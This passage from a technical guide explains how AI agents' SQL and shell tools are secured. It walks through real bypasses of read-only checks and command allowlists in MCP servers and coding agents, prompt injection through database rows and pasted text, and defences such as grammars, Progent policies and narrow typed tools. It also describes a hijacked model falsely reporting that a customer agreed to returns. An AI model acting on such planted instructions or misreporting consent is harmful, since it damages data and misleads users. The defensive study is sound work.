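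Combining two weak checks doesn't necessarily make a strong one. ProxySQL, a program that sits between applications and their databases, used two in its tool `run_sql_readonly`. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-48774* (2026), the tool searched the text for forbidden pieces and compared the first keyword with a list of permitted ones. Sawicki, who found the flaw, adds in his own *CVE-2026-48774* that ProxySQL then sent the original string over a MySQL connection that accepted several statements at once. A query could therefore pass both checks if it began with a permitted word and its second statement contained nothing on the forbidden list. ProxySQL could have prevented this by not allowing multiple statements on the connection.

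### A parser that confirms the statement type

A parser turns the query into a tree, much as the database engine does. It can count the statements, ignore comments and distinguish a command from a word inside quotation marks, so it avoids most of the problems above. The handler can then accept only queries that consist of a single SELECT statement.

Checking the statement's type is not enough, though. In PostgreSQL, a SELECT statement can start with a WITH clause, which prepares a temporary result for the main query to use. That clause can delete rows and return them as its result, so the check has to examine the whole parse tree, not just the root. It also has to account for functions, because the parser can identify a function's name but not what the function does.

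In its restricted mode, Postgres MCP Pro, an open-source server by Crystal DBA, checks queries against a list of permitted node types (the kinds of branch in a parsed query's tree) and a list of permitted functions. This design is stronger than a keyword list because it refuses anything its developers did not consider, but OSV's *CVE-2026-85620* (2026) records that it still failed.

A function in a query usually produces a value, such as a rounded price. PostgreSQL also lets a function replace a table after the word FROM, and gives this use its own node type. *CVE-2026-85620*, by IONIX, a company that scans for exposed systems, traces the flaw to this difference. The server's code permitted both node types but checked the function's name against the list only when the function was used as a value, so a forbidden function could still run after FROM.

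Some of those functions read files on the database server, so an attacker could fetch passwords, encryption keys and configuration files. IONIX notes that the attacker could not change anything. The tool was literally read-only, but it still exposed its users to theft from the host. A read-only transaction does not prevent this, because reading a file is not a write. Callahan (2026) reports in *Postgres MCP Pro Restricted-Mode Bypass Exposes the Gap in AI Database Security* that restricted mode already used such transactions.

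VulnCheck's *Postgres MCP Pro 0.3.0 Restricted-Mode Bypass via FROM-Clause Function* credits George Chen with discovering the flaw and rates its severity 9.2 out of 10. Callahan dates his report to 6 June 2026. When the flaw became public in early September, the fix was still awaiting review and no fixed version was available. In the meantime, an operator could protect the server's files by using a login without permission to read them.

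### A read-only transaction

A transaction is a group of statements that the database treats as a unit. If a program opens one as read-only, PostgreSQL rejects any write to the shop's tables until the transaction ends. The handler doesn't have to inspect the text, because PostgreSQL rejects even a DELETE hidden in a WITH clause or a function.

Anthropic's reference MCP server for PostgreSQL, which it published as an example for other developers, relied on this. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) goes through its handler, which does five things on each call:

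1. It takes a connection from a pool, a set of open connections that all calls share.
2. It begins a read-only transaction.
3. It sends the model's query to the database.
4. It rolls the transaction back, which ends it and undoes any changes.
5. It returns the connection to the pool.

The flaw is in the third step. The engine ends a transaction when it receives a statement to do so, whether that statement comes from the handler or from the model's query. Because the driver accepted several statements in one string, the query could end the transaction and then write to the database. When the handler then tried to roll back, no transaction was left, and PostgreSQL only issued a warning. In Datadog's demonstration, a user asks a chatbot to run a query that is supposedly part of a migration, and the query deletes all the tables in the database.

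Datadog calls this SQL injection, and it fits Su and Wassermann's definition even though the tool is supposed to run any query. The handler's own statements before and after the query form a template with room for one statement between them, and the attacker's input contains more than one.

A read-only login would have protected the tables, and Datadog recommends using one. But it would not stop the attacker from changing the settings of the connection, which then goes back to the pool for other users. Datadog set the query time limit to one millisecond in this way. Almost every later query on that connection would fail until the server discarded the connection, which it does by default after ten seconds of inactivity.

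The repair sends the query as a prepared statement because PostgreSQL allows only one SQL statement in each. The shop's `get_order` uses a prepared statement to keep values separate from commands, but this query has no separate values. The repaired handler also closes the connection after each call, so any changed settings are lost.

This repair was slow to reach users, and Anthropic did not publish the corrected code as a new package. Anthropic released the server on 19 November 2024, and a researcher reported the flaw eight days later. Datadog found the flaw independently and reported it, with a patch, on 1 April 2025. Zed Industries, which makes a code editor and maintained its own version of the server, received the patch on 9 April and applied it that day. Anthropic corrected its source code on 29 May and archived the project the same day, along with other servers it considered unready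 for production.

Although the flawed package's project had been archived, the package was still getting 21,000 downloads a week from npm, the main public source of JavaScript packages, and about 1,000 a week from Docker Hub in August 2025. Some of these users may have limited the risk by using a read-only database login.

### Three attempts to repair pgAdmin

Ten months after Datadog's publication, the same flaw appeared in pgAdmin 4, a popular program for managing PostgreSQL databases. Its AI Assistant also runs model-written queries inside a read-only transaction. NVD's *CVE-2026-12045 Detail*, a June 2026 entry in the US government's vulnerability database, explains how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The attacker writes instructions into any part of the database that the assistant may read, such as a row or a table comment, and the model then produces a query that ends the transaction.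 If the pgAdmin user is logged in as an administrator, the attacker can also run commands on the database's host. That condition is plausible because people often use pgAdmin for administrative work.

The developers' first repair combined the other checks. The query had to parse as exactly one statement and begin with one of six permitted words, including SELECT and WITH. The developers kept the read-only transaction behind this check to stop writes that it would miss in a WITH clause or a function. This was sensible because the parser check would keep the query inside the transaction.

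pgAdmin's check lasted six weeks. OSV's *CVE-2026-17351* (2026) attributes the failure to two parsers handling backslashes differently. pgAdmin used the Python library sqlparse, which takes a backslash before a quotation mark to mean that the quoted text continues. PostgreSQL, in its default settings since version 9.1, treats that backslash as an ordinary character, so the quoted text ends at the quotation mark. An attacker could therefore write a query that sqlparse parsed as a single SELECT, which the check would allow, but that PostgreSQL ran as four statements, one of which ended the transaction.

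The pgAdmin developers next tried to send the query as a prepared statement and let PostgreSQL count the statements, which had worked for Anthropic's server. They turned this on with an option in the call to the database driver, but the driver silently ignores that option if another connection setting is blank. In pgAdmin, that setting is blank unless an administrator fills it in, so the second repair had no effect on a default installation.

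The corrected version sets the value directly on the connection that the assistant uses. The developers tested it against a running PostgreSQL 18 database, which accepted the attack under the old setting and rejected it under the new one. This test matters because the code of the second repair had looked right. The final repair also counts statements with the program that will run the query instead of sqlparse, so two programs can no longer disagree about the count.

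Here are the affected versions and repairs for the main cases:

| Server | Check that failed | Affected versions | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExecuteAutomation database server | Begins with SELECT | Up to 1.1.0 | None listed |
| Apache Pinot server | Begins with SELECT | Up to 1.1.0 | Login option only |
| Apache Doris server | Validator for the first part of the query | Up to 0.6 | Patch of December 2025 |
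| AWS server for PostgreSQL | Keyword list | Before 1.1.7 | 1.1.7 |
| AWS server for MySQL | Read-only check misled by comments | Up to 1.0.21 | 1.0.23 |
| Postgres MCP Pro | Parser with list of functions | Up to 0.3.0 | None by early September 2026 |
| Anthropic's reference server | Read-only transaction | Up to 0.6.2 | Only in Zed's version, from 0.1.4 |
| pgAdmin 4 AI Assistant | Read-only transaction, then parser | 9.13 up to, but not including, 9.17 | 9.17 |

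### How common the flaw is

The largest collection of such cases comes from Maximilian Hildebrand, an independent penetration tester (someone who attacks systems with permission to find their weaknesses). In July 2026 he published a series on read-only bypasses in 14 SQL servers for MCP, according to Vivek (2026), in *MCP Servers for SQL*. Vivek, whose company sells database dashboards, reports that the failures fell into three patterns:

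- Some servers had an incomplete denylist, for instance one that missed a command for changing a database user's password.
- Some validated the query too loosely and let through several statements, or a write attached to a WITH clause.
- Some pasted a tool's arguments straight into SQL, which is the ordinary injection flaw of the careless `find_orders`.

The official server for MariaDB, a database closely related to MySQL, was one of the 14. In at least one case, Hildebrand could combine bypasses to run his own code on a PostgreSQL host. The patterns agree well with the cases above, but Vivek does not say how many servers showed each one. He also does not say how Hildebrand chose the servers or how many he tested, so the 14 failures don't show how common the problem is. Vivek dates Datadog's study to April 2026, eight months too late, so his summary is not a reliable source for details.

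Akamai reviewed about 300 servers, and its post reports flaws in three. That 1% is a poor measure of how often SQL checks fail. Many of the servers presumably have no SQL tool, and one of the three flaws was a missing login, not a failed check. Akamai also calls the three "representative samples" of a wider problem, and its automated analysis may have missed some flaws.

Public vulnerability records cannot fill the gap. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) tried to collect them and confirmed only 24 MCP flaws among 119 candidate records. It covers records up to February 2026, before most of the flaws described here became public, and does not claim to be complete. Records also exist only for software that somebody examined and found faulty, so a server whose read-only check works gets no entry.

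These cases also don't show that anyone has used the flaws against a real business. They rest on researchers' demonstrations and developers' own analysis, and HOL says its write-up does not claim active exploitation. The severity scores, which reach 10 out of 10, estimate how much damage an attack could do and how easy it would be, not whether one has happened. But a lack of reports is only weak evidence that no attacks have occurred, because an attack through planted text looks like any other call to `run_sql` until somebody reads the query.

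## Allowlists, parsers and grammars

An allowlist states what the agent may do, and the software refuses everything else or refers it to a person. This is the opposite of keyword lists and lists of forbidden commands. It follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, because forgetting an entry blocks useful work but doesn't help an attacker.

An allowlist lets harm through when an entry permits more than its author meant. This happens easily with shell commands, because many programs do very different things depending on their options.

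### Argument injection

Some coding agents run a short list of "safe" programs without asking the user, for example to search files or look through a project's history. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents*, which the security company published in October 2025, describes how its researchers got past the approval step in three popular agents. (RCE, or remote code execution, means that an attacker runs his own code on someone else's machine.)

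A typical check looks up the program's name in a list such as `find`, `grep`, `ls`, `cat` and `git`. Most of these agents then start the program without a shell, so an attacker can't add a second command after a semicolon. Many of them don't check the options, though. If *L* is the list of names, and a command consists of a program *p* and its arguments *a*, the check accepts

{(*p*, *a*) : *p* ∈ *L*}

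An allowlist of program names permits every listed program with any combination of arguments. Some arguments make an ordinary search program write a file or start another program. In argument injection, an attacker gets such an argument into a command the agent is allowed to run.

The researchers needed only one prompt for each of the three agents:

- The first agent could run a project's tests without approval. The test program has an option that names another program to run the tests with, and the researchers used it to start programs that were not on the list.
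- The developers of the second agent had filtered out the best-known dangerous options. Two other listed programs had no such filter. One of them could write a file, and the other could then run it.
- The third agent had a separate handler for each program, which built the command from the model's input. The search handler added the search term to the arguments unchanged. If a term begins with a dash, the program takes it for an option.

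The second agent's allowlist included a denylist of command options, which let some dangerous options through, just as a denylist of commands lets through some dangerous commands. Trail of Bits calls this kind of filtering impractical because the usual programs have hundreds of options between them.

It recommends a sandbox as the main defence. Where that isn't possible, it describes separate handlers as much better than a list of safe commands, as long as the handlers start programs without a shell and keep the user's input apart from the options. Developers who still want a list should keep it very short and compare it regularly with public catalogues of ordinary programs that attackers can misuse.

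### A checker for shell commands

A more careful checker can avoid most of these problems. Suppose the shop's developers want to let their coding agent do two things without approval. It may run `wc -l` on a file in the `reports` folder, which counts the file's lines, and it may run `ls` without options on a folder in the project. The checker would work like this:

1. It splits the line as the shell would. `wc -l reports/may.csv && ls reports` contains two commands, and both have to pass.
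2. It refuses or refers any line with a value that only the shell will fill in. In `ls $HOME`, the checker can't be certain which folder the shell will insert.
3. It finds commands inside other commands and judges them by the same rules. `timeout 5 wc -l reports/may.csv` starts `wc` and stops it after five seconds, so the checker needs a rule for `timeout` and must also check the `wc` command.
4. It checks the program and its arguments together. `wc -l` passes, while `wc` with an option that the developers haven't listed does not.
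5. It refers everything else to a person, including any notation that it doesn't recognise.

Let *A* be the set of permitted commands, each with its options and arguments. If the checker splits a line *x* into the commands *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, it accepts the line only when

*c*ᵢ ∈ *A* for every *i* from 1 to *n*

This design also makes parse mismatches easier to prevent. The checker only has to parse the strings it accepts the same way the shell does, whereas a denylist filter has to parse every string correctly. The checker can therefore support a small, simple part of the shell's language and leave the difficult parts to step 5.

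Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, follows some of these steps. According to Zed's *Tool permissions*, the editor splits chained commands and compares each part with the user's patterns. A code change, *Reject shell substitutions in terminal tool commands*, deals with the second step. If the user has set patterns for shell commands, Zed refuses any command containing a substitution such as `$FOO`, because a pattern can't match a value that isn't known yet. This rule doesn't apply when the user has allowed all commands.

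If nobody is there to approve a command, the software has to refuse it. Docker offers a "restricted" mode for its agent that runs calls known to be safe and denies everything else without asking. But Docker describes this mode as "not a security boundary" and recommends a sandbox for real isolation.

One reason for this caution is that a checker examines only the command. The command that runs the website's tests, for example, executes whatever the test files contain. A coding agent can usually edit those files, so if the developers permit that command, the agent could put any program into a test and run it.

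### Continue's permissions

Of the eleven open-source agents Adversa AI surveyed, only Continue, a coding agent, had a check that withstood its bypass attempts. SecurityWeek reports that Adversa tried 21 bypass cases on Continue and none ran without permission. *GuardFall*, Adversa's report, takes this as evidence that developers already know how to fix the problem. However, Adversa chose the cases itself, so the result covers only the tricks it knew about.

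Continue's *Tool Permissions* describes three permission levels. A tool set to "allow" runs automatically, one set to "ask" needs the user's approval, and one set to "exclude" is hidden from the agent. By default, read-only tools are set to "allow", while the shell tool, Bash, and the tools that change files are set to "ask". When Continue runs without a user present, it removes all the "ask" tools.

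Users can also write rules about a tool's main argument. For example, `Write(**/*.ts)` allows writing to any file whose name ends in `.ts`, the usual extension for TypeScript code. This allowlist entry specifies both the tool and its argument, as in step 4.

The documentation also shows several ways to lose this protection:

- One of its examples allows all shell commands except those that begin with `npm install`. This is a denylist with a single entry.
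- Plan mode, which is supposed to be read-only, removes the tools for writing files but keeps the shell tool, and a shell command can write files.
- Auto mode allows every tool without asking. It also overrides the user's own exclusions.

Even on the default settings, an unusual command goes to a person for approval, and most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command.

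### Programs without a shell

Instead of parsing the shell's language correctly, developers can avoid using it. The shop's coding agent might have a tool that searches the website's code:

```python
def search_code(term):
    return subprocess.run(
        ["grep", "-r", "-F", "--", term, "src"],
        shell=False)
```

The list in square brackets is an argument array. The operating system starts `grep` and passes it the other items as separate arguments, without a shell interpreting them first. If the search term contains a semicolon or a dollar sign, `grep` searches for that character. `-r` makes it search all subfolders, and `-F` makes it treat the term as plain text. `--` marks the end of the options, so `grep` still treats a term that begins with a dash as a search term. Trail of Bits recommends this separator for every handler that passes a model's input to a program, though developers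 should check that the program supports it.

The model can only choose the search term. The handler fixes the folder, so the tool can't search the `.env` file that holds the database password if that file is outside `src`.

An argument array gives much less protection if the model fills in all of it. A tool that takes any program name and any arguments has no shell grammar to misread, but it is still an omnibus tool because it can start any program on the machine, including a shell.

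### Pre-registered queries

Developers can write every database query in advance and let the agent choose among them. Some GraphQL servers already work this way for ordinary websites and apps. *Security*, part of the official GraphQL guide, calls the stored queries "trusted documents".

When developers build a new version of their app, their build software sends all the app's queries to the server. The server stores each one with an ID, usually a hash (a short code calculated from the query's text). The app later sends the ID instead of the query. GraphQL's *Trusted documents (allowlist)* tells server developers to reject any request that has no ID or an unknown one. A mistake in calculating the hash is fairly harmless, because the server won't find the ID and will reject the request.

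A similar technique, automatic persisted queries, also replaces queries with hashes, but only to save network traffic. If the server doesn't recognise the hash, the app sends the full query and the server stores it. Anyone can add a query this way, so the technique gives no protection.

The shop could register three operations for its support agent: looking up an order, listing the customer's orders and opening a return. To look up an order, the agent would send the operation's ID, such as `order_status`, and the order number. The developers could see in the log which operation the agent used, and they could withdraw one operation without affecting the others.

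Someone still has to review queries before they go on the list, because a developer can accidentally write an unsafe one. GraphQL's *Trusted documents* recommends code review and automatic checks. The first version of `get_order`, for example, was missing an ownership check.

Pre-registration works only when the developers know the queries beforehand. GraphQL's guide rules it out for public services, where outsiders write their own queries. It wouldn't suit the shop's sales agent either, because the staff's questions are unpredictable.

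### A grammar for one kind of query

A formal grammar, a set of rules that determines which strings are valid, is a compromise between allowing a fixed list of queries and allowing all of SQL. It lets developers decide what form a query may take without writing every query.

OpenAI lets developers add a grammar to a custom tool, which takes free text instead of structured arguments. OpenAI's software then limits the model, at each step, to tokens that could still lead to a string the grammar allows. Without a grammar, a custom tool that runs Python or SQL is an ordinary omnibus tool. Developers can write the grammar as a regular expression, a compact notation for text patterns, or in a notation called Lark.

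Here is a small Lark grammar for reading one order from the shop's database:

```
start: "SELECT " columns " FROM orders WHERE order_id = " NUMBER
columns: COLUMN (", " COLUMN)*
COLUMN: "order_id" | "status" | "shipped_on"
NUMBER: /[1-9][0-9]{0,8}/
```

The first line gives the form of the whole query. The second allows one or more column names, separated by commas. The third lists the three permitted columns, and the last allows a whole number of up to nine digits.

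The query from the beginning of the parcel example fits this grammar:

`SELECT status, shipped_on FROM orders WHERE order_id = 58213`

A parser matches it from left to right:

| Text | Part of the grammar |
|---|---|
| `SELECT` | Fixed text |
| `status` | COLUMN |
| `,` | Separator, so another column must follow |
| `shipped_on` | COLUMN |
| `FROM orders WHERE order_id =` | Fixed text |
| `58213` | NUMBER |

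Nothing is left over, so the parser accepts the query. Now suppose an attacker tries to get at the staff accounts:

`SELECT status FROM staff_accounts WHERE order_id = 58213`

The parser accepts `SELECT` and `status`. After a column, the grammar allows only a comma or the fixed text that begins with `FROM orders`. The query has an `s` where the `o` of `orders` should be, so the parser rejects it. The parser would also reject a second statement or an extra condition after the order number, because the grammar allows nothing there.

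Developers need to write the permitted table and column names into the grammar themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* contains a longer grammar for queries about orders, but that grammar accepts any valid name for the table and for the columns the query returns. It requires conditions on `total_amount` and `order_date`, so a query on a table without those columns would fail in the database, but a table of supplier orders might well have both.

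OpenAI's example also shows how a grammar can lead to wrong answers. The prompt asks for the five most recent orders per customer, above a certain amount and after a certain date. The grammar can't express "per customer", so the model wrote a query for the five most recent orders overall. In its comments, OpenAI mentions only that the query has the right syntax. Shop staff who got this result would see no error message warning them that it answers a different question.

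Larger grammars can express more, but they are harder to get right. OpenAI warns that its API may reject a grammar that is too complex, and that a model may produce long or repetitive text that is valid but meaningless. The API also doesn't support some Lark features. A grammar that covers most of the sales staff's questions would take much longer to review than the four lines above.

### Checking the query again on the server

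A grammar at OpenAI restricts what the model writes, but the shop's handler will run whatever string reaches it. That string may come from a different model without the grammar, or from another program that connects to the same MCP server. The handler therefore needs its own check:

```python
parser = Lark(GRAMMAR)

def query_orders(query):
    parser.parse(query)  # stops with an error if the query doesn't fit
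    return db.query(query)
```

The restriction may also fail on the provider's side. In the forum thread *Custom Lark tool outputs are not guaranteed to conform to the CFG?*, a developer questions whether OpenAI's custom tools always follow the context-free grammar (CFG). One reply suggests testing the grammar offline with LLGuidance, the software that OpenAI uses to enforce it. This is weak evidence of a fault, but the check on the server takes almost no extra work.

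Tools with ordinary schemas have a similar problem. If a developer doesn't set strict mode, OpenAI's newer API applies it when the schema is compatible. Otherwise, the API falls back to best effort and reports `strict: false` in its response. A developer who overlooks that line may wrongly believe that the arguments always match the schema.

The check on the server could also have a parse mismatch, as pgAdmin's did. The shop's grammar makes this unlikely because it allows no quotation marks, backslashes or comments. For more safety, the handler could build a new query from the column names and number in the parsed one, so that PostgreSQL never receives the model's text. The tool would then do nearly the same thing as `get_order` and need the same ownership check.

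### Progent's rules for tool arguments

The checks so far are the same for every request, but what an agent needs depends on its task. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, propose rules that change with the task. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under certain conditions on its arguments. For the shop, a rule might be:

`allow get_order when order_id in [51877, 58213]`

Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the call against the rules. It applies the "forbid" rules first, then the "allow" rules, and blocks any call that matches neither. The agent normally gets an error message with the reason and can try something else.

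A language model writes the first set of rules, or policy, from the user's request, and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Attackers could exploit these changes, so Progent compares each new policy with the old one. Let *P*(*c*) be the result of applying policy *P* to a call *c*. If the policy permits the call, the result is *c* itself. The set of permitted calls is then

*A*(*P*) = {*c* | *P*(*c*) = *c*}

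A new policy *P*′ is a narrowing if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

A new policy is an expansion if it permits at least one call that the old policy blocked. Otherwise it is a narrowing. Progent checks which it is with an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a logical formula can be true. It applies narrowings automatically, but expansions need approval.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to work through a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first, the rules only let the agent search for that email. The list includes summarising recent emails and posting the summary on Slack, so the model proposes rules for three more tools, which is an expansion. When the agent learns that the user's Slack name is `alice`, the model limits Slack messages to that name, which is a narrowing. One of the emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. No rule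 allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call. If the attacker also fools the model into proposing a rule that allows sending email, the solver classifies it as an expansion.

The solver classifies both Alice's legitimate request and the attacker's request as expansions, so whoever approves them has to identify which one is legitimate.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks that plant instructions in an agent's data. AgentDojo covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, while ASB has ten other scenarios. Here is how often the attacks succeeded:

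| Benchmark | Defence | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | None | 39.9% |
| AgentDojo | First policy only, without updates | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo | Updates, with every expansion approved | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo | A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |
| ASB | None | 70.3% |
| ASB | Updates, with every expansion approved | 3.9% |
| ASB | Rules written by hand | 0% |

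Agents completed about as many normal tasks with Progent as without it. On AgentDojo, updating the policy improved task success more than keeping the first policy. A simpler defence, which removed whole tools without checking their arguments, did worse on both security and task success. This supports checking a tool's arguments as well as its name.

The main results, 1.0% and 3.9%, come from runs that approved every expansion automatically, which Shi and colleagues chose to represent a careless user. The solver's check therefore blocked nothing in those runs, so most of the protection came from policies that a model wrote. The first policy alone, which the model writes before it sees any untrusted text, reduced attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so asking a person about each one seems practical, at least for tasks like these.

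These tests used GPT-4o, now an old model, and mostly the benchmarks' ready-made attacks. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it. Attackers who can revise their text after each attempt, like those in Google DeepMind's experiment, might do better against Progent too.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for relying on a model to ignore malicious instructions when it updates the policy. The solver addresses this problem only if somebody rejects the bad expansions of the policy. The paper also points out that Progent covers only tool calls, so an attacker can still influence what the agent writes to the user. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and also exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as persuading a shopping agent to prefer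 the attacker's product.

Like Claude Code's classifier, Progent assumes that the user is honest, but the shop's customer may be the attacker. The shop would therefore have to use ordinary code to create the rule for `get_order`, limiting it to the order numbers that belong to her account.

Progent supports fixed rules that take priority over the model's. The paper claims that the combined policy can never permit more than the fixed rules do, but under its own procedure, a call that matches no fixed rule goes on to the model's policy, which may allow it. So if the fixed rules only forbid calls, they are another denylist.

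Rules like these work best when a tool has several typed arguments. A rule for `get_order` can list the permitted order numbers, and a rule for a Slack tool can name the recipient. `run_sql` has only one argument, the query, and a Progent rule can only compare its text with fixed values or a regular expression.

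## Splitting a general tool into narrow ones

If developers know which tasks their agent routinely does, they can replace `run_sql` with a few narrow tools that each take typed arguments and run a fixed query.

### From a query log to a list of tools

Suppose the shop's staff spend two weeks pretending to be customers. The agent has `run_sql` and a copy of the database filled with invented data, and the handler logs 1,000 queries. The developers then go through seven steps:

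1. Collect the strings. The log should include the request that led to each query, because the SQL alone doesn't show what the customer wanted.
2. Group the strings by operation. Replacing every value with a placeholder makes the queries for orders 58213 and 51877 identical. A person then merges groups that do the same job in different words.
3. Write one tool for each frequent group. Somebody has to decide whether the agent should be doing the job at all, since a log can also contain frequent mistakes.
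4. Replace free text with typed values, such as a whole number or a choice from a list.
5. Take the user's identity from the login session and not from the model.
6. Put reads and writes in separate tools, so that each tool can have its own approval rule.
7. Decide what happens to the rare requests that are left.

The result might look like this:

| What the queries did | Number | Decision |
|---|---|---|
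| Looked up one order | 520 | `get_order` |
| Listed or counted a customer's orders | 210 | `list_my_orders` |
| Looked up the names of tables and columns | 150 | No tool needed |
| Recorded a return | 90 | `open_return` |
| Anything else | 30 | A member of staff replies |

The 150 queries about names will no longer be needed because the developers will write those names into the fixed queries. The last 30 include a change of address and a request for an old invoice. If one of these turns up often enough, the developers can write a fourth tool for it.

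### The three new tools

The model receives these definitions:

```json
[
  {
    "name": "get_order",
    "description": "Return the status and shipping date of one of the customer's orders.",
    "inputSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": { "order_id": { "type": "integer" } },
      "required": ["order_id"],
      "additionalProperties": false
    }
  },
  {
    "name": "list_my_orders",
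    "description": "List the customer's orders with status and shipping date.",
    "inputSchema": { "type": "object", "additionalProperties": false }
  },
  {
    "name": "open_return",
    "description": "Open a return for one of the customer's delivered orders.",
    "inputSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "order_id": { "type": "integer" },
        "reason": { "enum": ["damaged", "wrong_item", "unwanted"] }
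      },
      "required": ["order_id", "reason"],
      "additionalProperties": false
    }
  }
]
```

The handlers contain the SQL:

```python
def get_order(session, order_id):
    return db.query(
        "SELECT status, shipped_on FROM orders"
        " WHERE order_id = $1 AND customer_id = $2",
        order_id, session.customer_id)

def list_my_orders(session):
    return db.query(
        "SELECT order_id, status, shipped_on FROM orders"
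        " WHERE customer_id = $1",
        session.customer_id)

def open_return(session, order_id, reason):
    return db.query(
        "INSERT INTO returns (order_id, reason)"
        " SELECT order_id, $3 FROM orders"
        " WHERE order_id = $1 AND customer_id = $2"
        " AND status = 'delivered'",
        order_id, session.customer_id, reason)
```

The website fills in `session` when the customer logs in. It doesn't appear in any schema, so the model can't supply it. Using `session` adds the ownership check that the first version of `get_order` lacked. `list_my_orders` takes no arguments, so the model can only decide whether to call it. The model can also use it to answer the customer who wanted to know how many parcels she had received this year, by counting the shipping dates.

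`open_return` checks the order and records the return in one statement. If the order belongs to someone else or hasn't arrived yet, the inner SELECT finds nothing, so the database adds no row.

### One attack that fails and one that works

Suppose an attacker opens an account and sends a message telling the model to list the email addresses of all customers. With `run_sql`, the model needs one SELECT. With the new tools, even a model that obeys completely has nowhere to go:

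- If it asks for `run_sql`, the agent's software finds no tool of that name and returns an error.
- If it writes SQL into `order_id`, validation rejects the call because the value isn't a whole number.
- If it tries other people's order numbers, the database finds no order with that number and the attacker's customer ID.

None of the three queries reads an email address, so no combination of calls returns one. The new tools also remove one route for prompt injection. `get_order` returns only a status and a date, so an instruction hidden in a delivery note no longer reaches the model.

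Suppose a scammer posts a fake discount code on a forum, and a customer pastes it into the chat. The "code" contains an instruction to return everything she has ordered. The model calls `list_my_orders`, finds three delivered orders and calls `open_return` for each with the reason "unwanted". The calls succeed because every argument has the right type and every order is hers. The shop can make this attack harder by requiring her to click a confirmation button on the website before the INSERT runs. Ordinary code has to enforce this check, because a model following the scammer's instructions may wrongly report that she has already agreed.

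The damage is three returns that the staff have to cancel. With `run_sql` and a full login, the same pasted text could have emptied the orders table.

### The case for one general tool

The most obvious drawback of narrow tools is that their definitions take up space in the model's input. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of five MCP servers whose 58 tools take up about 55,000 tokens before the conversation starts. Anthropic has seen definitions reach 134,000 tokens in its own systems. The five-server example averages about 950 tokens per tool. At that rate, a separate tool for each of the shop's 160 table-and-verb pairs would take up about 150,000 tokens, while `run_sql` needs only a few lines.

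Models also choose tools less accurately when they have more of them. Anthropic lists wrong tool selection and incorrect parameters as the most common failures, especially when tools have similar names. It tested a search tool that lets the model load tool definitions only when it needs them. On a set of MCP tasks with large tool libraries, Claude Opus 4 improved from 49% to 74% and Claude Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%. Anthropic ran these tests internally on its own product, and both models are now old. The smaller gain for the newer model suggests that long tool lists may be becoming less of a problem, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

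Splitting a general tool into many narrow ones can still lower an agent's performance, even when the agent can search for the tools it needs. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) compared agents that had to find their tools by searching with agents that received exactly the right tools for each task. The searching agents scored 8.4 points lower on average.

Narrow tools can't handle requests their developer didn't foresee, and the sales agent's users ask new questions every day. *The Tool Illusion* (2026), a study of agents that use websites, found that overly task-specific tools often made agents less general and less useful. Agents rarely or never called some of the more complex tools, so a developer's work on such tools may be wasted.

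Finally, models have read an enormous amount of SQL, shell and Python during training, but they have never seen `open_return`. The best measurements of this advantage are for Python. *Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) cites a comparison of 14 models by Patel and colleagues, in which 11 did at least as well calling tools through code as through ordinary tool calls. Rai's own experiment used a simulated company with 42 tools and 119 tasks. In one set-up, the model received all 42 tool definitions and made ordinary calls. In the other, called code mode, it received two general tools, one to search for functions and one to run a Python script that calls them.

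| Model | Tasks completed, ordinary calls | Tasks completed, code mode | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 84% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 70% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 90% |

Gemma's small gain in completed tasks could be chance. The result also depended on how well Rai had documented the functions. When he removed the descriptions of what each function returns, Nemotron completed 16.0% of the tasks and Gemma 66.4%, both far worse than with ordinary calls. Familiarity with Python is not enough if the model has to guess what a function returns. Code mode is also weak support for `run_sql`, since its scripts still call narrow functions.

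These drawbacks are serious for an agent with hundreds of tools but hardly matter for the shop's support agent, which has three. Anthropic says its search tool is less useful with fewer than ten tools. The argument about unforeseen requests is harder to answer, and for the sales agent it is probably decisive.

### Merging steps without accepting strings

Developers can reduce the number of tools without going back to a free-form string. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents — with agents* warns that "more tools don't always lead to better outcomes". Anthropic has often seen developers make the mistake of wrapping each existing function of a program in its own tool, whether or not an agent needs it. It recommends a few tools for specific, important jobs. For example, one `schedule_event` tool that finds a free time and books it can replace three tools for listing users, listing events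 and creating an event. A `get_customer_context` tool can fetch a customer's details, transactions and notes in one call.

Following this advice shortens the list of tools, as using a general tool would, but the advice doesn't endorse general tools, because it leaves the choice of steps to the developer. The developer of `schedule_event` decided in advance which steps it performs, and the model supplies only the people and the time. With `run_sql`, the model chooses the steps as well.

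A merged tool can allow an agent to do less than the tools it replaces. With three separate tools, an attacker could make the agent list every user in the company without booking anything. The merged tool, `schedule_event`, doesn't have to return that list. Similarly, `open_return` prevents the model from skipping the ownership check and going straight to the INSERT.

Merging several reads into one tool can also expose more data than necessary. `get_customer_context` returns the notes and transactions even when the question was about a phone number, and the notes may contain planted text. A developer who merges reads should leave out the fields that the job doesn't need.

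Developers can also cover many queries with one tool that has typed fields. *Querying Databases with Function Calling* (2025) proposes a tool of this kind for databases and reports that four models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used it very effectively. Such a tool might suit some of the sales staff's questions, but its developers would still have to decide which tables and columns to offer.

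### Direct comparisons

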